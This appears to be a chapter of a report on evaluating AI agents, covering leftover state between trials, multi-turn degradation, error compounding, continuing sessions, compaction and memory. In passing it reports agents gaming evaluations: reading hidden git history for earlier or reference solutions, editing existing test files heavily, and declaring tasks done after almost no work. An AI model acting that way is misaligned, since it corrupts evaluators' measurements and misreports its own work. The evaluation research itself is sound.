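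Other shared conditions influence an agent's choices. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes a test of whether coding agents would choose Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, when the prompt named no provider. The machine's user name was "azureuser", so the word "azure" appeared in every file path the agent saw. The agent chose Azure, and the evaluators could not tell whether the user name had influenced it. Microsoft recommends using neutral folder names and recording the operating system and software versions for each result.

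### Leftovers from earlier trials

Anthropic advises starting every trial from a clean environment, unless the evaluator wants to test memory that persists between sessions. Leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources can make several trials fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability.

Data left over from earlier trials can also raise scores, as it did when Claude read the version history from those trials. Git, the usual version-control program, keeps old versions of the code in a hidden folder, so an evaluator who restores only the visible files may leave an earlier solution in place.

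Anthropic gives no figures for this case, but a calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving an issue unaided and makes five trials in the same repository. Suppose also that once one trial succeeds, every later trial finds the solution and copies it.

| | Full reset before each trial | Solutions left behind |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 30% | 61% |
| pass@5 | 83% | 83% |
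| pass^5 | 0.2% | 30% |

Pass@5 does not change, because no earlier success can help the first one. Pass^5 rises from nearly zero to 30%, because a success in the first trial now guarantees success in the other four. The agent therefore looks twice as capable and far more consistent than it is.

When agents are tested on websites, the changes left by one trial are often stored in a database. WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, checks stored data as well as the page, for example to confirm that an agent placed an order. If nobody restores the data between trials, an order from one trial could make the next trial pass before the agent has done anything. An earlier order could also change the correct answer to a question about a customer's purchases, while the grader still expects the old answer.

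Parallel trials on one copy of a site can affect each other. Two agents using the same account might change each other's shopping baskets, and the outcome would depend on which acted first. Resetting the site before each trial would not prevent this, and a reset while another trial is running could erase that agent's work. The evaluator can avoid both problems by giving each parallel trial its own copy of the site, or by running the trials one at a time with a reset between them.

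## How earlier turns affect later ones within a task

Each step within a trial depends on the steps before it, even when resets and separate copies stop one trial from affecting another. The model reads its own earlier messages and tool calls before it writes the next one, and it acts on files, databases or web pages that it has already changed.

Suppose a coding agent fixing a bug wrongly concludes that a program stores dates in US format. The error may persist and leave one fault in the finished code. The agent may correct it, for example after a failed test shows a European date. The error may also cause others, if the agent rewrites three more functions to match its mistaken belief. An evaluator who records only whether the final code passes cannot tell how the error developed.

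### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs on requests that a user reveals gradually. They split 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces, covering code, database queries, software commands, school mathematics, table captions and summaries. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. One mathematics problem is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he builds 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds the other facts in later turns.

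The experimenters tested 15 models, with ten runs per instruction in each condition. Models kept 95% of their score on the original instruction when all its pieces arrived together in one message, so the rewording did little harm. Scores fell by 39% on average when the pieces arrived over several turns, even though the scoring favoured these longer conversations, because a model could answer at every turn and only its best answer counted.

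Laban and colleagues conclude that this loss comes mostly from models becoming less consistent rather than less able. For each instruction, they define aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Spreading instructions over several turns lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%.

That split depends heavily on how aptitude and unreliability are defined. Four of the six kinds of task score each run as either 0 or 100. If a model goes from ten successes in ten runs to three, its aptitude stays at 100 while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. Aptitude falls only when the model almost never succeeds, so most drops in the success rate appear as higher unreliability. The result still shows that models could complete most of the tasks in some conversations.

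A further test gives better evidence that the earlier conversation itself does harm. It used four of the six kinds of task:

| How GPT-4o received the instruction | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 |
| Pieces over several turns | 59.1 |
| Pieces over several turns, repeating the earlier ones each time | 65.3 |
| Pieces over several turns, then all of them again in a final message | 76.6 |

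In the last row, GPT-4o ends up with the same information as in the second row but scores 14 points lower. The main difference is the conversation before the final message, which includes the model's own replies. Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too soon, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on their earlier wrong answers. The longer conversation may also have contributed.

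Lowering the temperature to 0 cut GPT-4o's unreliability to 2.8 points when the whole instruction came in one message, but left it at about 30 points when the instruction was spread over several turns. A small difference in an early reply probably changes what the simulated user writes next, and the conversations then diverge.

### Models that read their own mistakes

The snowball experiment changes several things at once, since the model lacks information early on and also sees its own bad answers later. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of past errors with a much simpler task. The prompt lists common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total.

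A turn counts as correct if the model changes the total by the right amount, even if the total was already wrong. Every turn is about equally difficult, so a fall in accuracy cannot come from harder questions.

Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of those that answered without reasoning first, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of mistakes. With a fully correct history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were still almost perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy fell as the share of mistakes rose.

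Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from training models to predict likely text, because a history full of mistakes makes another mistake a likely continuation. Larger models performed better with long histories but were no less sensitive to errors in them.

### What newer models have changed

Models that reason before they reply can avoid this effect. With reasoning on, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were right or wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer to those answers, which may explain the result. For models without reasoning, deleting the earlier history reduced the effect, but telling them to check their work did not fully remove it.

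Reasoning also increased the number of additions a model could do in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 could do no more than six without reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 4 could do 432 and GPT-5 could do 2,176 with reasoning.

Reasoning models also do worse when a request arrives in pieces. The two that Laban and colleagues tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the other models, and their replies were 33% longer on average. Longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) finds a similar loss on questions that require several facts, whether or not the model can look up documents.

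*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) trains a model by rewarding it for waiting when it cannot yet answer. This raised the model's performance in multi-turn conversations from 62.6% to 75.1%.

### Multiplying the success rates of steps

A common way to predict performance on a long task is to multiply the success rates of its steps, as the chain score q¹⁰ did for ten subtasks. Sinha and colleagues use the same rule as a baseline, again assuming independent steps and no repairs. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of an error-free run falls to s after this many steps:

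H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has an even chance of completing 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point therefore lets the agent complete ten times as many steps with the same chance of success.

A related model uses the hazard, which is the chance that the next step fails if every earlier step has succeeded. If the hazard is λ at every step, the chance of T correct steps is (1 − λ)^T. Toby Ord applied this idea to AI agents in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), measuring a task's length by how long it would take a person. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take about 19 minutes, but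 would reach 99% only on tasks shorter than a minute.

The hazard covers only runs that have had no error so far, so what happens after a first error does not affect the chance of an error-free run. An average step success rate also includes runs that have already gone wrong. Multiplying these averages gives the correct chance of an error-free run only if runs with an earlier error are as likely as clean runs to get the next step right, or if any differences happen to cancel.

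### Why the product comes out too low

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, work out how far the product can be from the truth. Write p_k for the share of all runs in which step k is correct, and C_k for the chance that every step before k is correct. Write q_k for the chance that step k is correct when every earlier step was. If R is the chance that all T steps are correct, their Proposition 2 is equivalent to

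R − p_1 × p_2 × … × p_T = sum, for k from 2 to T, of C_k × (q_k − p_k) × p_(k+1) × … × p_T

q_k − p_k = ρ_k × sqrt(p_k(1 − p_k)) × sqrt((1 − C_k) / C_k)

where ρ_k is the correlation between success at step k and having no earlier errors. If these correlations are positive, the product is too low. The last square root grows as error-free runs become rarer, so even a weak correlation can matter a great deal in a long run.

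Lin and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent carries out chores through text commands. Two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, played 134 games several times each, with at most 50 steps per run. A planning program worked out how many steps remained after each action, and an action counted as correct if it did not increase that number. For Qwen, multiplying the average success rates gave these results:

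| | First 20 steps | All 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no error, according to the product | 49.0% | 13.9% |
| Measured chance of no error | 62.2% | 27.4% |

The product was too low at every length beyond a few steps. Differences between runs can produce this pattern, so it doesn't prove that errors spread from one step to the next.

An agent with a 95% chance of success at each of ten independent steps has a 60% chance of an error-free run. Suppose instead that half of the runs are easy, with a 99% chance of success at each step, and half are hard, with a 91% chance. The average success rate per step is still 95%, but the chance of an error-free run rises to 65%, the average of 0.99¹⁰ and 0.91¹⁰. No step affects any other, and the steps are correlated only because an error suggests that the run is a hard one.

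Errors that do spread can push the result in the same direction. Suppose a third agent has a 98% chance at each step until its first error and an 80% chance afterwards:

| Agent, over ten steps | Product of average step rates | True chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 95% at every step | 60% | 60% |
| 99% in half of runs, 91% in the rest | 60% | 65% |
| 98% until the first error, then 80% | 70% | 82% |

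An evaluator who finds that the product is too low therefore cannot tell from this alone whether errors spread or runs differ in difficulty. The average success rate at each step can help distinguish the two. It falls from 98% at the first step to 95% at the tenth for the agent whose errors spread, but stays at 95% for the agent with easy and hard runs. However, the rate would also fall if later steps were harder.

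Even very weak correlations between steps can make the estimated chance of an error-free run far too low. In the example with easy and hard runs, the correlation between any two steps is only 0.034. Over 50 steps, multiplying the per-step success rates gives an 8% chance of no error, while the true chance is 31%.

The constant-hazard model also fails when some runs are harder than others. The average hazard in that example starts at 5% and falls to 3.6% by the tenth step, because most of the runs still error-free by then are easy. A half-life estimated from short tasks would therefore underestimate the agent's performance on long tasks. For the agent whose errors spread, the constant-hazard model describes error-free runs exactly, because their hazard stays at 2%.

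Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) write in *Beyond pass@1* that "a confused agent tends to stay confused", and they expect the resulting correlation to make performance fall faster as tasks get longer. Errors that lead to further errors lower the average step success rate and any score that gives credit for partial progress. But if the average success rate at each step is held fixed, positive correlation makes error-free runs more common, because it concentrates the errors in fewer runs.

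Peng, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *EvoGenUI-Bench*, found the same pattern in stronger models. In each of their 150 tasks, a model builds a web page and then revises it four times. Claude Opus 4.7 passed all five turns in 37.3% of tasks. If its results at each turn were independent, the expected rate would be the product of its five pass rates, or 23.4%. All eight models passed all five turns more often than this calculation would predict. Peng and colleagues suggest that this is because the tasks differ in difficulty.

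A rough calculation partly supports them. The benchmark has three types of task, on which Claude passed 82.4%, 81.2% and 61.2% of turns. If turns of the same type were independent and equally hard, Claude would pass five in a row about 27% of the time, averaged across the types. The remaining 10 points could come from differences within each type or from carry-over. Each model attempted each task only once in the main experiment, so we can't tell from the results which explanation is right.

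Across all of Qwen's runs in ALFWorld, the correlation between success at a step and having no earlier errors was 0.079. Because games were repeated, Lin and colleagues could also compare only runs of the same game, and the correlation fell to 0.035, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.067. Differences between games therefore probably account for much of the original correlation. Llama's correlation within games was 0.021, with an interval that included zero.

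Stricter definitions of a correct step gave much stronger correlations within games. When a step had to bring the agent closer to its goal to count as correct, the correlation was 0.395 for Qwen and 0.265 for Llama. Since repeats of a game are equally difficult at the start, these correlations are fairly good evidence that earlier steps affected later ones. They do not show that errors in particular were spreading, because an agent's choice of which room to search first, for example, could affect many later steps without being an error.

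Multiplying an agent's stated confidence in each answer can instead overestimate its chance of getting the whole chain right. In a separate test with chains of four questions, Lin and colleagues found that the models' overconfidence about each answer compounded, making the product far too high.

### What follows a first error

An agent can still complete a task after an error, so the success rate differs from the chance of an error-free run. In ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the first one came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later reached a point where it had no more work left than before the error.

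However, Qwen succeeded in only 10% of runs with an error, and Llama in 8%. Qwen's overall success rate was 51%, which implies that it succeeded in about 78% of its error-free runs. Lin and colleagues explain that agents used so many steps undoing errors that too few remained to finish the task. This is plausible, but harder games probably cause both more errors and more failures, so the gap overstates the effect of an error.

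Feedback can help agents repair mistakes. In the gated mode of OmicsBench, the first retry raised scores more than the second. Shaked and Nagisetty treat the gains from retries as an upper limit on real repair, because an agent can also keep changing its answer until it passes.

### Are later turns simply harder?

When an agent receives no feedback, its OmicsBench scores fall after the first subtask. All 14 combinations of model and harness lost between 0.06 and 0.12 by the second turn, on a scale from 0 to 1. Through the seventh turn, scores stayed below the first-turn level in all but one case. The drop occurred even in newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

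Carry-over could cause both this drop and the lower scores on dependent subtasks, but so could the order of the subtasks. OmicsBench gives agents the subtasks in order of dependency, so the first never needs an earlier result, and later ones may require harder analysis. An evaluator could tell these explanations apart by giving the agent a later subtask in a fresh session with correct inputs. Suppose an agent scores 0.60 on the first subtask and 0.50 on the fifth. If it still scores 0.50 on the fifth in a fresh session, that subtask is probably harder. If it scores 0.60, the loss came from the earlier work or the long conversation.

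Real conversations raise the same problem. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tests models on patients' medical questions and their follow-ups. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on opening questions to 59.0 on later ones, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. Follow-up questions may be more specific or harder to answer. The number of conversations also drops from 238 at each of the first three questions to 40 at the sixth, so the last scores come from a different group of patients.

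In *EvoGenUI-Bench*, later turns are harder by design, because the page must meet each new request and all the earlier ones that still apply. The average pass rate was similar at the first two turns, then fell to 39.4% at the third and 35.1% at the fourth. Peng and colleagues examined 110 cases in which a model passed one turn and failed the next. In 58 of them, the revision broke something that had worked before. In the other 52, the earlier features still worked and the model failed only on the new request, which may have been too difficult.

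## How one task affects the next in a continuing session

An agent's earlier steps affect its later ones within a task, and they can also do so across tasks when a session continues without a reset. The agent starts each new task with the conversation and files from earlier ones. These can save it work or mislead it, even when the tasks are unrelated.

### The same tasks with and without a reset

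Froger and colleagues tested agents on the same tasks, with the same graders, in isolated trials and in continuing sessions. They compared each task's scores across the two settings, so a difference cannot come from later tasks being harder. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro.

Besides the 420 issues from SWE-Bench Pro, the study uses 255 tasks from GAIA2, which tests personal assistants on a simulated smartphone with email, messaging, calendar and contacts. These tasks come in two groups, Search and Execution, and fill 20 sessions of 4 to 20 tasks each. The two benchmarks differ in what survives from one task to the next:

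| | GAIA2 | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Carries over | Carries over |
| Agent's own files | Carry over | Carry over |
| Separate memory | Carries over | None |
| Environment | Phone data stay as the agent left them | Repository returns to the correct starting version |
| Trials per task in each condition | 5 | 3 |

GAIA2 has 160 Execution tasks, but only 95 could share sessions. In the original benchmark, every task starts with the same phone data. In a session, one task can make another impossible, for example by cancelling a meeting that a later task has to move. Froger and colleagues therefore looked for orders in which a correct solution never does this. A program compared the changes each task requires, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, looked for conflicts the program had missed. The 65 discarded tasks probably alter shared data more than the rest, so the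 results may understate how much tasks affect later ones through the phone's data. The agents' mistakes stayed in the data and could harm later tasks.

### Averages that hold while consistency falls

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed close to their isolated averages, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points on average:

| Model and tasks | Average, isolated | Average, continuing session | Change in average | Change in pass^k |
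|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Search | 87.6% | 86.2% | −1.4 | −1.2 |
| Opus 4.6, Execution | 83.2% | 80.2% | −3.0 | −6.3 |
| Opus 4.6, SWE-Bench Pro | 51.0% | 50.2% | −0.8 | −4.0 |
| GPT-5.4, Search | 90.2% | 92.1% | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, Execution | 70.9% | 68.2% | −2.7 | −13.7 |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-Bench Pro | 53.8% | 53.6% | −0.2 | −7.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro, Search | 81.3% | 76.0% | −5.3 | −16.3 |
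| DeepSeek v4 Pro, Execution | 70.1% | 63.8% | −6.3 | −8.4 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro, SWE-Bench Pro | 50.4% | 44.3% | −6.1 | −10.7 |

The 95% interval for DeepSeek's change on Execution runs from a loss of 13.8 points to a gain of 1.2.

Pass^k here requires success in all five trials on GAIA2 and all three on SWE-Bench Pro. It fell in eight of the nine rows, and in seven of those it fell by more than the average did. Pass@k, which requires only one success, never changed by more than 2.6 points. Continuing sessions therefore rarely made agents unable to solve a task, but agents solved tasks less consistently.

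The results for Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro show how an average can hold while consistency falls. Its average, pass@3 and pass^3 together imply roughly how many of the three trials succeeded on each issue:

| Successful trials | Share of issues, isolated | Share of issues, continuing session |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 44% | 40% |
| Two | 9% | 13% |
| One | 3% | 4% |
| None | 44% | 43% |

Fewer issues had three successes and more had one or two. The average barely moved because it gives partial credit for one or two successes, while pass^3 gives none.

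Session histories can produce this pattern. The three trials of an issue run in separate sessions, so each follows a different history. If p is the agent's chance of solving an issue, averaged over the histories that might come before it, then the average score estimates the mean of p over all issues, and pass^3 estimates the mean of p³.

Suppose an agent working in isolation has a 100% chance of solving one issue and a 20% chance of solving another. In a session, the history sometimes hurts its performance on the first issue and sometimes helps on the second, so the chances become 80% and 40%. The average success rate is 60% either way, but the average pass^3, the chance of solving an issue in all three attempts, falls from 50% to 29%.

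The published figures for continuing sessions are inconsistent for GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, which looks like the most striking case. They give a pass^3 of 36.9% and a pass@3 of 60.2%, which leaves 23.3% of issues with one or two successes. Even if the agent solved all of those twice, its average would be 36.9 + (2/3) × 23.3, or 52.4%, but the published average is 53.6%. If that average and the pass@3 are right, and every issue had three graded trials, pass^3 must be at least 40.4%, so it fell by at most 4.1 points, not 7.6.

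The study gives no confidence intervals for pass^k. If each of the nine changes were independent and equally likely to be a rise or a fall, eight or more falls would occur about 2% of the time. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because all three models worked through the same tasks in the same order.

Because the order is fixed, an issue that tends to mislead an agent about the next one can do so in every session, and a different order might give a different score. Scores do not seem to decline steadily over a session, at least on GAIA2, where Froger and colleagues found no clear link between a task's position and its change in score.

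### Less exploration and unchecked assumptions

All three models did less work per task in continuing sessions, writing 20% to 60% fewer tokens. On GAIA2, the drop began at the second task, when the conversation was still far too short to fill the context window (the amount of text a model can read at once). Lack of space therefore does not explain the drop.

On SWE-Bench Pro, the agents inspected 24% to 32% fewer files in a continuing session than in isolation, and they started editing sooner. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 seem to have benefited from already knowing the repository, since they saved effort and their average scores held steady. DeepSeek v4 Pro cut its output by 60% and made broad edits early. It also changed existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 times in isolation.

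On GAIA2, the agents used Python scripts more, which they saved and could reuse. Some scripts, like the one that stopped at 130 contacts, fetched a fixed number of records. Others checked that they had fetched everything. Across 1,574 trials, agents succeeded 77.2% of the time with a fixed limit and 86.7% with a check. This comparison is observational and pools all models and tasks. A model that writes careless scripts may make other mistakes too, so the limit may not account for the whole gap.

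A saved script can link the results of tasks that are far apart in a session. If the script is limited to 130 contacts, the limit doesn't matter when the answer is among the first 50, but it can cause every task that depends on the 131st to fail. The same script could therefore cause failures in the third and fifteenth tasks, with successes in between.

Carry-over can also raise scores for the wrong reasons. In a pilot run that the researchers excluded, a misconfigured container left the repository's hidden history in place. The agents learned in early tasks to look there for the reference solutions, and by the third task they succeeded every time. They never did this in isolated trials, because each reset erased what they had discovered.

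### Keeping more of the history

When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, which developers call compaction. With a window of 200,000 tokens, GPT-5.4's harness typically compacted the conversation seven times in a SWE-Bench Pro session.

If lost information were the main problem, a larger window should help. Froger and colleagues tried a window of 1 million tokens, which held nearly the whole history, and every model did worse:

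| Model | Change from isolated average, 200,000-token window | Change from isolated average, 1-million-token window |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | −0.8 | −7.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.2 | −4.3 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | −6.1 | −15.1 |

With a context window of only 32,000 tokens on GAIA2, the harness had to summarise even during isolated trials, and isolated scores fell by 2 to 12 points. At this size, Opus 4.6 scored 5.6 points higher on Search in continuing sessions than in isolation, perhaps because its saved scripts did work that no longer fitted in the window.

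Summaries also changed how agents worked on the tasks that followed. DeepSeek v4 Pro wrote 29% as many tokens as in isolation in the two SWE-Bench Pro tasks before a summary, and 46% as many in the two tasks after one. The other models also did more work after a summary, but pass rates did not clearly change.

### Compaction as a source of dependence

When compaction replaces a conversation with a summary, whatever the summary leaves out is missing from every later task, unless the agent can find it elsewhere. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, varied how long the conversation could grow before compaction, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. When replicating research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens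 or more, but that result comes from only three papers with two runs each.

An agent's score can stay stable even after the agent loses some of its instructions. In one of the benchmarks, agents rebuild an existing program under three rules against cheating, which appear only in the first message. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. The agents could recover the goal and their progress from files, but they had no other copy of the rules. In real coding sessions, summaries were about six times as likely to drop instructions about how to work and what to leave alone as they were to drop descriptions of what to build. An agent that has lost such an instruction may violate it in every later task of the session.

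A summary can change the meaning of even the information it keeps. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that a summary restates the agent's situation in new words, which can make an open question look settled.

The effect of compaction is hard to measure by comparing runs with and without it. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), runs with compaction succeeded 41.1% of the time and runs without it 23.4%. But agents that stopped early never reached the point where compaction would have happened, so this difference does not show that compaction helped. Comparing individual steps suggests that it hurt. When compaction had removed an earlier output that the agent needed, the agent's work passed the first check 77.2% of the time, compared with 84.5% when the output was still there. Retries closed most of that gap but required about twice as many extra checks.

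*CompAct-Bench* (2026) starts from tasks that an agent has already completed without compaction. Agents completed 68.5% of these tasks with the best compaction method and 56.7% on average across methods. Some of this loss might have occurred without compaction, since an agent that solves a task once may fail it on a second attempt.

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) comes closer to isolating the cause. The experimenters hold the task and the decision point fixed, change only the version of the history that the agent sees, and sample its next action 24 times under each version. Recent steps influenced the agent's choice less when they had been summarized than when they were kept word for word. The test cannot fully distinguish among missing facts, distorted facts, and facts that the agent fails to use.

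### Training agents in continuing sessions

If some of the loss comes from how models handle a long history, training should reduce it. Froger and colleagues tested this by training Muse Glimmer-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Their method, Seq-RL, starts from a saved session of about 100,000 tokens and has the model do six more tasks without a reset. The reward for each task depends mostly on its own result and partly on the results of later tasks.

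All the training tasks resembled those in GAIA2, and none involved software. The researchers then tested each version of the model on SWE-Bench Pro:

| Training | Isolated | Continuing session | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.8% | 25.6% | −20.2 |
| Single tasks, no history | 46.3% | 24.4% | −21.9 |
| Six tasks in a row, no earlier history | 47.6% | 36.9% | −10.7 |
| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% | −6.3 |
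| Six tasks in a row after a long history (Seq-RL) | 48.0% | 42.0% | −6.0 |

Training on isolated tasks did not help in continuing sessions. Training with a long history removed most of the gap. Training on six tasks in a row added little further accuracy but cut the model's output by 41%. The model trained with Seq-RL also spent more turns running tests, 2.7 per task compared with 1.1 for the original model.

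Seq-RL raised the score in continuing sessions by 16.4 points and the isolated score by only 2.2, so an isolated evaluation would have missed most of the improvement. The experiment covers one model, whose initial gap was much larger than those of the three larger models. It does not show how much the larger models would gain from training.

### Inherited code and inherited conversation

Agents in the SWE-Bench Pro sessions never had to build on their own code, while those in *SWE-Milestone* inherited both their code and their conversation. Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, separated the two. They gave seven models 100 chains of related bugs, with 304 bugs in total, under three conditions:

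| What the agent inherits | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Correct fixes for earlier bugs, new conversation | 58.9% |
| Its own earlier fixes, new conversation | 36.5% |
| Its own earlier fixes, same conversation | 36.9% |

On average, the inherited code accounted for the whole loss, and keeping the conversation made almost no difference. But GPT-5.5 gained 4.6 points from keeping it.

When GPT-5.5 started from correct earlier fixes, it fixed 61.2% of the first bugs in a chain and 75.9% of the third bugs, so the later bugs were not harder. When it started from its own fixes, it fixed 62.5% of the first bugs and 28.2% of the third. The 58.9% baseline may be somewhat high, because Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which another model had fixed most of the bugs from correct starting points. Nearly all the chains contain three bugs, so they do not test the effect of very long conversations.

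Keeping the conversation history can help when an agent continues working on the same problem. In *RevengeBench* (2026), agents run repeated experiments to work out the rules another program follows and write a copy of it. GPT-5 closed 71.9% of the initial gap between its copy's behaviour and the original's when it kept its history, and 67.2% when the experimenters cleared the history each round. Three other models also did better with their history.

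### Returning to an unfinished task

A conversation that mixes tasks may do more harm when the agent has to find something in it. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents 200 main tasks, each in stages. In one condition the stages follow one another directly, and in the other the agent works on four other unfinished tasks between stages. Every task has its own copy of the repository, so work on one task does not change the code of another.

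All seven agents solved fewer of the main tasks after interruptions, losing 11.5 points on average. The agents included newer models than those in the study by Froger and colleagues. Claude Opus 5 fell from 53.5% to 41.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 52.5% to 38.0%. With interruptions, GLM-5.3 replaced Opus 5 in first place.

Some of the loss may come from a time limit. Each session allowed only three extensions when an agent ran out of time, and an agent has more chances to use them up in a session with five tasks.

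A further test suggests that the mixed history causes much of the loss. Chang and colleagues added software that selects the parts of the conversation relevant to the current task and keeps notes on each task's progress. With interruptions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score rose from 31.5% to 47.0% and GLM-5.3's from 43.0% to 48.5%, nearly matching their scores without interruptions. The software changed the uninterrupted scores by no more than half a point, so it seems to have solved a problem specific to switching.

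In Froger and colleagues' sessions, agents finished each task before starting the next and rarely needed to recover earlier requirements, which may help explain why their losses were smaller. A score from such a session may therefore overstate how well an agent can handle several unfinished tasks at once.

### Several tasks at once or one at a time

Siu, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *ChainWorld*, joined tasks from OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use, into 347 chains of two to four. Agents received all the tasks of a chain in one prompt, or one at a time in a continuing session:

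| Model | Chains completed, all tasks at once | Chains completed, one task at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 31% |
| Opus 4.7 | 11% | 17% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 2% |

The grading may explain part of the gain. When all the tasks come at once, the grader checks everything at the end, so an agent fails if its later work spoils an earlier result. When they come separately, the grader checks each task only once, as soon as the agent finishes it. Each agent also attempted each chain only once per condition.

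Agents sometimes made almost no attempt at later tasks. In a sample of failed runs, the agent declared a later task done after at most one action in 15% of failures when the tasks came as separate requests, compared with 1% when they came together. This is an extreme form of the reduced effort that Froger and colleagues measured.

When the tasks in a chain came one at a time, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 63% of them. If all tasks were equally hard and their results independent, it would complete about 27% of chains, close to the measured 31%, so results within these short chains may be only weakly linked. But *ChainWorld* did not test the same tasks in isolation, so it cannot show whether a continuing session raised or lowered the success rate on individual tasks.

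In *StaminaBench*, Sobal, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how long agents can keep going before their first failure. An agent builds a small web server and then receives up to 100 change requests. After each one, a program tests the whole server, and the session ends if any test fails. Seven open models each attempted 20 sessions with several harnesses. The best combination of model and harness completed 6.2 requests on average, including the initial build.

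Feedback made sessions much longer. With the OpenCode harness, GLM-5 completed an average of 4.5 requests without feedback. It completed 57.0 when it saw detailed test results and could retry twice, but 10.7 when it was told only that something had failed. If its chance of success were the same at every request, these averages would imply success rates of about 82%, 99% and 91% per request. Feedback also keeps known faults from carrying over, because the session continues only after every test passes.

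Some sessions ended because of the harness rather than the code. The OpenHands harness raises an error when an agent sends the same message four times in a row, and every later request in the session then fails. With up to ten retries allowed, this error ended 13 of GLM-5's 20 sessions. An evaluator who kept such a session going would record consecutive failures that all came from one fault.

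## State that survives from one session to the next

Closing a session clears the conversation, but the agent may start its next session with notes, files and accounts that earlier sessions changed. The company that hosts the model may also have changed it in the meantime. Four kinds of thing can persist:

- written memories, such as a note that a customer prefers short replies;
- saved files and skills (a skill is a stored procedure that the agent can reuse);
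- changes to outside accounts and databases, such as an order or a cancelled meeting;
- changes that the provider makes to a hosted model, or to the software and machines that run it.

Together these form a latent state, which affects whether the agent succeeds but does not appear in a list of passes and failures. A faulty reset can leave this state behind, but developers also design many agents to keep it.

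### From writing a note to acting on it

A memory affects a later task in four steps: the agent writes it, a memory system stores it, the agent retrieves it, and the agent acts on it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*, describe this cycle with three operations, which in simplified notation are:

m = Retrieve(M, s, h)

a ~ π(s, h, m)

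M ← Update(M, h)

M is the whole memory, s is the current task, and h is what has happened so far in the session. The agent retrieves part of the memory, m, and draws its next action, a, from its policy, π. When the session ends, the system updates M, and the next session starts with the new version.

Suppose an agent buys a camera on Monday and has to buy a lens that fits it on Friday. Any of the four steps can make it buy the wrong lens:

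| Step | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Write | The note says "bought a camera" but leaves out the model |
| Store | A later summary merges several notes and drops the model |
| Retrieve | A search for "lens" does not find the note about the camera |
| Act | The agent reads the right note and still picks the wrong lens |

An evaluator who records only pass or fail sees a success on Monday and a failure on Friday in all four cases. In the first case, the mistake that caused the failure happened in a session that passed. To tell the cases apart, the evaluator needs a copy of the memory after each session and a log of what the agent retrieved.

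### Tasks that need facts from earlier sessions

MemoryArena, a benchmark by He and colleagues, uses tasks like this one. It has 701 chains of subtasks, covering shopping, group travel, web search, and problems in mathematics and physics. A chain has about seven subtasks on average, each in its own session. Every chain starts from the same state, with an empty memory.

The researchers gave a small GPT-5 model either its full history or one of nine memory systems. Five of these condense or reorganise experience, and four search a store of past records:

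| What the agent has from earlier sessions | Shopping subtasks completed | Shopping chains completed | Web searches solved | Physics problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
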